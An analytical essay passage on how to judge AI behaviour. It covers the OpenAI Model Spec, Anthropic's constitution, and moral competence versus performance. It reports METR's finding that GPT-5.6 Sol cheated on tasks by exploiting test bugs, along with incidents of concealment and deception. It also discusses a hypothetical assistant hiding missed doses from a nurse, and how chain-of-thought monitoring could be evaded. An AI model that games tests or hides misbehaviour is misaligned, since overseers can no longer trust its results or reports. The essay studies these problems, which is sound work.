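Developers who cannot write a rule for every conversation can still describe how they want a model to behave and use that description to guide its training and testing. Two companies have published long documents of this kind.

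The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, come first, followed by rules that OpenAI sets for particular circumstances, instructions from developers (here, the businesses that build products on the model), instructions from users, and guidelines that hints in the context can override. Suppose the company that sells the kitchen assistant has instructed it to ring a relative about any missed heart tablet. The company is the developer and the patient is the user, so its instruction outranks her wish unless a higher rule forbids the call. The ranking determines whose instruction applies, but not whether the patient has a right to keep the missed tablet secret.

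OpenAI deliberately judges its models by correct behaviour rather than moral choice. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model complies with the Model Spec if it writes the plan and violates it if it dwells on the need to justify selling tobacco. A model can therefore behave incorrectly by raising a moral objection, even a sound one.

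Judging a model against OpenAI's Model Spec is close to the correctness view, with the maker's specification as the standard. OpenAI hopes that making the spec public will help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow the spec. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet follow it fully.

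But parts of the Model Spec are harder to check. For actions with side effects, OpenAI gives considerations to balance, such as preferring reversible steps and avoiding bad surprises. Two careful testers could disagree about whether the invitation to coffee was a bad surprise. OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broad skills and dispositions, including reasoning well about human values. The document also keeps changing. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a 29 October 2026 revision with clearer guidance on five core values, human intent and oversight.

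Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more openly on judgement and character. It wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. The constitution uses words we normally keep for human beings, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". An earlier version was a list of separate principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it now prefers to explain why it wants certain behaviour rather than merely specify it. It thinks a model that understands the reasons will cope better with new situations than one that follows rules mechanically.

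Anthropic still uses some rules, and accepts that they can make a model more predictable. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. An inspector could check a response against that ban much as she checks the dispenser's log. But to judge whether the assistant showed wisdom when it invited the daughter for coffee, she would have to think about what a wise person would have done in that kitchen, and the patient might reasonably disagree with her answer.

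According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses Anthropic's constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can use both to train later versions. The constitution's explanations therefore affect a model as the rest of its training does, by changing its weights. A model trained this way might come to respond to the reasons in the text, or it might only learn to sound as though it did. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany finds the document full of language that treats Claude as human, and questions what Anthropic gains by addressing it to Claude.

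### Acceptable answers and relevant reasons

In 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

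Suppose the assistant rings the doctor instead of the daughter. If it does so because the patient asked for privacy, and would have rung the daughter otherwise, this is some evidence of moral competence. If it does so only because its training examples contained more calls to doctors than to daughters, it has performed well in this case without showing competence. Performance here means acting rightly. Competence is closer to making a good choice, but the assistant can have it without caring about the patient or deserving praise.

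Asking the assistant to explain itself isn't enough to establish its competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits Haas and colleagues with identifying a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath. The dispenser with a recorded justification was a crude facsimile, and a language model can produce a much better one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty raised by Haas and colleagues, that a model can answer from several contradictory moral outlooks. It might defend the call by adding up benefits when talking to one nurse, and condemn it by appealing to rights when talking to another.

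The practical reason to look for competence is to predict behaviour. Haas and colleagues, quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, call competence probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A parent who knew why Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices would worry about what he might charge when few customers were around. OpenAI makes much the same point about its models, which can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in unfamiliar situations.

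This is a problem for the correctness view. An inspector who has read the dispenser's program knows what it will do on future mornings, but she doesn't know this about the assistant if she has only marked its past answers as correct. She also needs to know what those answers depended on, even if she has no interest in praising or blaming the assistant.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, designed a test with this in mind. They object that earlier tests usually gave models tidy scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and then scored only the verdict. Theirs scores five abilities:

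- finding the morally relevant features of a case;
- judging how much each feature matters;
- connecting the features with moral reasons;
- combining them into a coherent judgement;
- noticing when important information is missing.

The last ability would be useful in the kitchen, where a good assistant would ask whether the patient had taken her tablet from a spare packet.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic than much of this research. It argues that recent papers exaggerated the weaknesses of language models, partly because open-ended questions don't bring out every analysis a model could give. In the study, leading models wrote rubrics for analysing moral cases, which captured 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in rubrics that people had written.

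That is good evidence that the models can identify what is relevant to a case, but weaker evidence about what drives their actions, since a person can write an excellent essay on honesty and then lie. The researchers set aside the philosophical question of how performance relates to genuine competence.

An engineer could get closer to an answer by changing one fact at a time. The assistant's decision about the daughter should probably change if the patient had never asked for privacy, but it should not change if the daughter were called Ruth instead of Anna. Some researchers already check whether a model's answers stay consistent when the wording changes slightly. A system that passed many such tests would have moral competence as Haas and colleagues define it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a stronger kind, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern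 for others, and denies that current models have it. Only this stronger kind comes close to what premise 1 requires of a good choice.

### Eleven hours or 270

Testers have to choose a standard before they can call a trained system's behaviour correct, even when the task has little to do with morality. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

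GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
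|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

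The model did the same things in all three rows. Many of the disputed runs were successes if the model only had to get a result that the scoring program accepts, but failures if it also had to use permitted means. Studying the runs more closely cannot settle which standard is appropriate, because that depends on what the tester wants to know. METR wanted to know how well the model could do the tasks as set.

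METR's definition of cheating doesn't mention intention or understanding, so it treats cheating as a kind of incorrect behaviour, even though the word sounds like an accusation. METR also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often cheating occurs. We would think no worse of a student who broke a rule that nobody had stated clearly. Under METR's definition, however, a run that used a disallowed strategy would still count as cheating, even if an unclear rule helped to explain it.

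### Leaving the scope and hiding the evidence

A company faces the same choice of words when it describes an incident in which a model misbehaved. It is judging conformity if it reports that the model went outside its authorised scope, but a report of what motivated the model is a claim about reasons, which needs different evidence.

OpenAI has a principle of the first kind. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare an assistant with a consultant working for a client. The assistant should act within a "scope of autonomy", and the user must have agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the actions, subgoals and costs involved. An inspector can check a log against an explicit agreement without asking why the model acted. An implicit agreement takes more thought. The nurse told the kitchen assistant to get help if the patient was in danger, and it isn't obvious whether that covers ringing a daughter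 the patient is keeping a secret from.

METR describes GPT-5.6 Sol in terms of both behaviour and moral choice. It says that the model had "undesirable propensities", and a propensity is only a tendency, like that of a worn tyre to burst. But it counts concealing misbehaviour among these propensities, and says that incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts to deceive. Concealing something means leaving it out in order to stop somebody discovering it.

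Suppose the assistant keeps a daily record for the nurse, and one day the record omits a missed dose. The assistant may have left it out by accident while shortening the record. Or its training may have rewarded records that pleased nurses, so that it now omits bad news whenever a nurse will read it. An engineer could test this by telling the assistant that the nurse will read some records and that others will go only to an automatic archive. If the assistant omits missed doses only from the records meant for the nurse, "conceal" describes the pattern better than "omit".

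METR has a practical reason to care about this difference, because a tester who counts only visible violations can't tell a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that has learned to hide it. METR found the model's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it was fairly overt and OpenAI detected and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

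For this reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem before answering. Penalising a model for what it writes there could teach it to leave out the revealing parts. The nurse would have the same problem if she scolded the assistant for every record of a missed dose. The records might improve because the patient was taking her tablets, or because the assistant had stopped writing down the ones she missed.
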